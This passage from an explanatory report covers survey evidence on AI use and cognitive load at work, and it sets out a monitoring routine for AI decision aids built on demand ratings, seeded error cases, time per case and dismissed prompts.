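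The second survey, BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), covered 11,749 employees in 14 markets. Among the 9,923 who used AI regularly, 41% reported a higher cognitive load since adopting it (48% of leaders and 37% of frontline employees). Yet 67% of regular users enjoyed their work more. Among people who had used AI for less than six months, those who reported a higher load were 43 percentage points more likely to enjoy their work. The gap was 21 points among people who had used it for more than a year. Some of the 41% were probably describing a challenge they liked, although BCG calls the figure "increased mental strain".

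Neither survey can separate the effect of AI from that of a heavier job. In *AI at Work*, 67% of respondents said AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work. A loan officer's cases might be half easy, with a mental demand of 30, and half hard, with a demand of 70, for an average of 50. If the bank automates the easy cases and gives the officer an aid that lowers the demand of the hard ones to 60, the average rises to 60. The officer then truthfully reports a higher load since AI arrived, although the aid made every remaining case easier. People with demanding jobs may also be the first to take up AI, so a high load may precede its use.

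An employer could separate the two by having the same people rate similar cases with and without the aid, or by introducing the aid to teams in a random order and comparing those who have it with those still waiting. One of the scribe trials in Gong and colleagues' review staggered the introduction this way with 66 clinicians over 24 weeks.

### A monitoring routine

An organization can do most of the monitoring with a log, one question and a small set of old cases. The limits in the table are suggested starting points, not established standards. The baseline should come from the second month of use, when people know the aid but have had little time to form bad habits.

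| What to record | How | When to redesign |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental demand** | One rating early and one late in the shift, on a random day every two weeks | The team's average stays 10 points above the baseline for two months on similar cases |
| **Seeded cases** | Six per person per month: two with wrong advice, two with right advice and two with none | Either reliance error passes the level at which the scaffold stops paying, or unaided accuracy falls by 10 points |
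| **Time per case** | The median, along with cases per person per day | Time falls by a fifth while overreliance rises, or late-shift demand climbs as caseloads grow |
| **Prompts dismissed** | The share closed unanswered or within two seconds | People dismiss more than half, or dismiss them as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right |

**Mental demand.** The NASA-TLX item is enough, since second-task and bodily measures are too intrusive for daily work. If 25 people give ratings and the changes in their individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the average change is about 8 points, so a lasting average rise of 10 points is unlikely to be chance. A widening gap between the early and late ratings is a sign of fatigue, and the first remedy to try is showing the scaffold on fewer cases. A fall in demand is an improvement only if people still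 catch the seeded errors.

**Seeded cases** work like the probe questions described earlier, but use old cases. The wrong advice should copy mistakes the AI has made, and the software should reveal each test as soon as the person has decided, before anyone can act on the decision. The break-even rule gives the overreliance rate at which a scaffold is no longer worth its cost. In the invented example, scaffold B reaches that point when overreliance climbs back to 47.5% if both kinds of error cost £20, or to 65.5% if accepting wrong advice costs £100.

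Twenty-five people would judge 150 cases with wrong advice in three months, which gives a margin of error of at least 8 percentage points. A result just over the limit therefore needs to be checked with more seeded cases, while one far over it means the aid needs a redesign. If unaided accuracy drops, staff need regular practice without the aid.

**Time per case.** People get faster as they learn, so a drop in time per case isn't evidence of a problem by itself. It is a warning sign if they also accept more of the seeded errors. If caseloads are the cause, changing the scaffold won't help much, and the manager should lower the target.

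The log should count how often people dismiss prompts when the advice is right and when it is wrong. People who dismiss 60% when it is right and 20% when it is wrong are using the prompts selectively and well, while those who dismiss 60% in both cases are clicking by habit. For prompts that require a typed answer, the log should also count answers that a person pastes in repeatedly.

Logs can show what to fix in a decision aid. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Nov et al., 2025) examined ten months of records from 75 health professionals at a New York health system where AI drafted replies to patients' messages. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital refined its instructions to the AI. The logs also showed that the system drafted replies to every message, although 80% of messages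 received no response, which left staff with extra drafts to look past. Drafting fewer would reduce their load even if the quality of the writing stayed the same.

Once or twice a year, the organization should also switch the scaffold off for a random half of the staff for a month, as long as errors that month would not be dangerous. If both halves accept the same share of seeded wrong advice, the scaffold has stopped working and the organization can spare staff the effort of using it.
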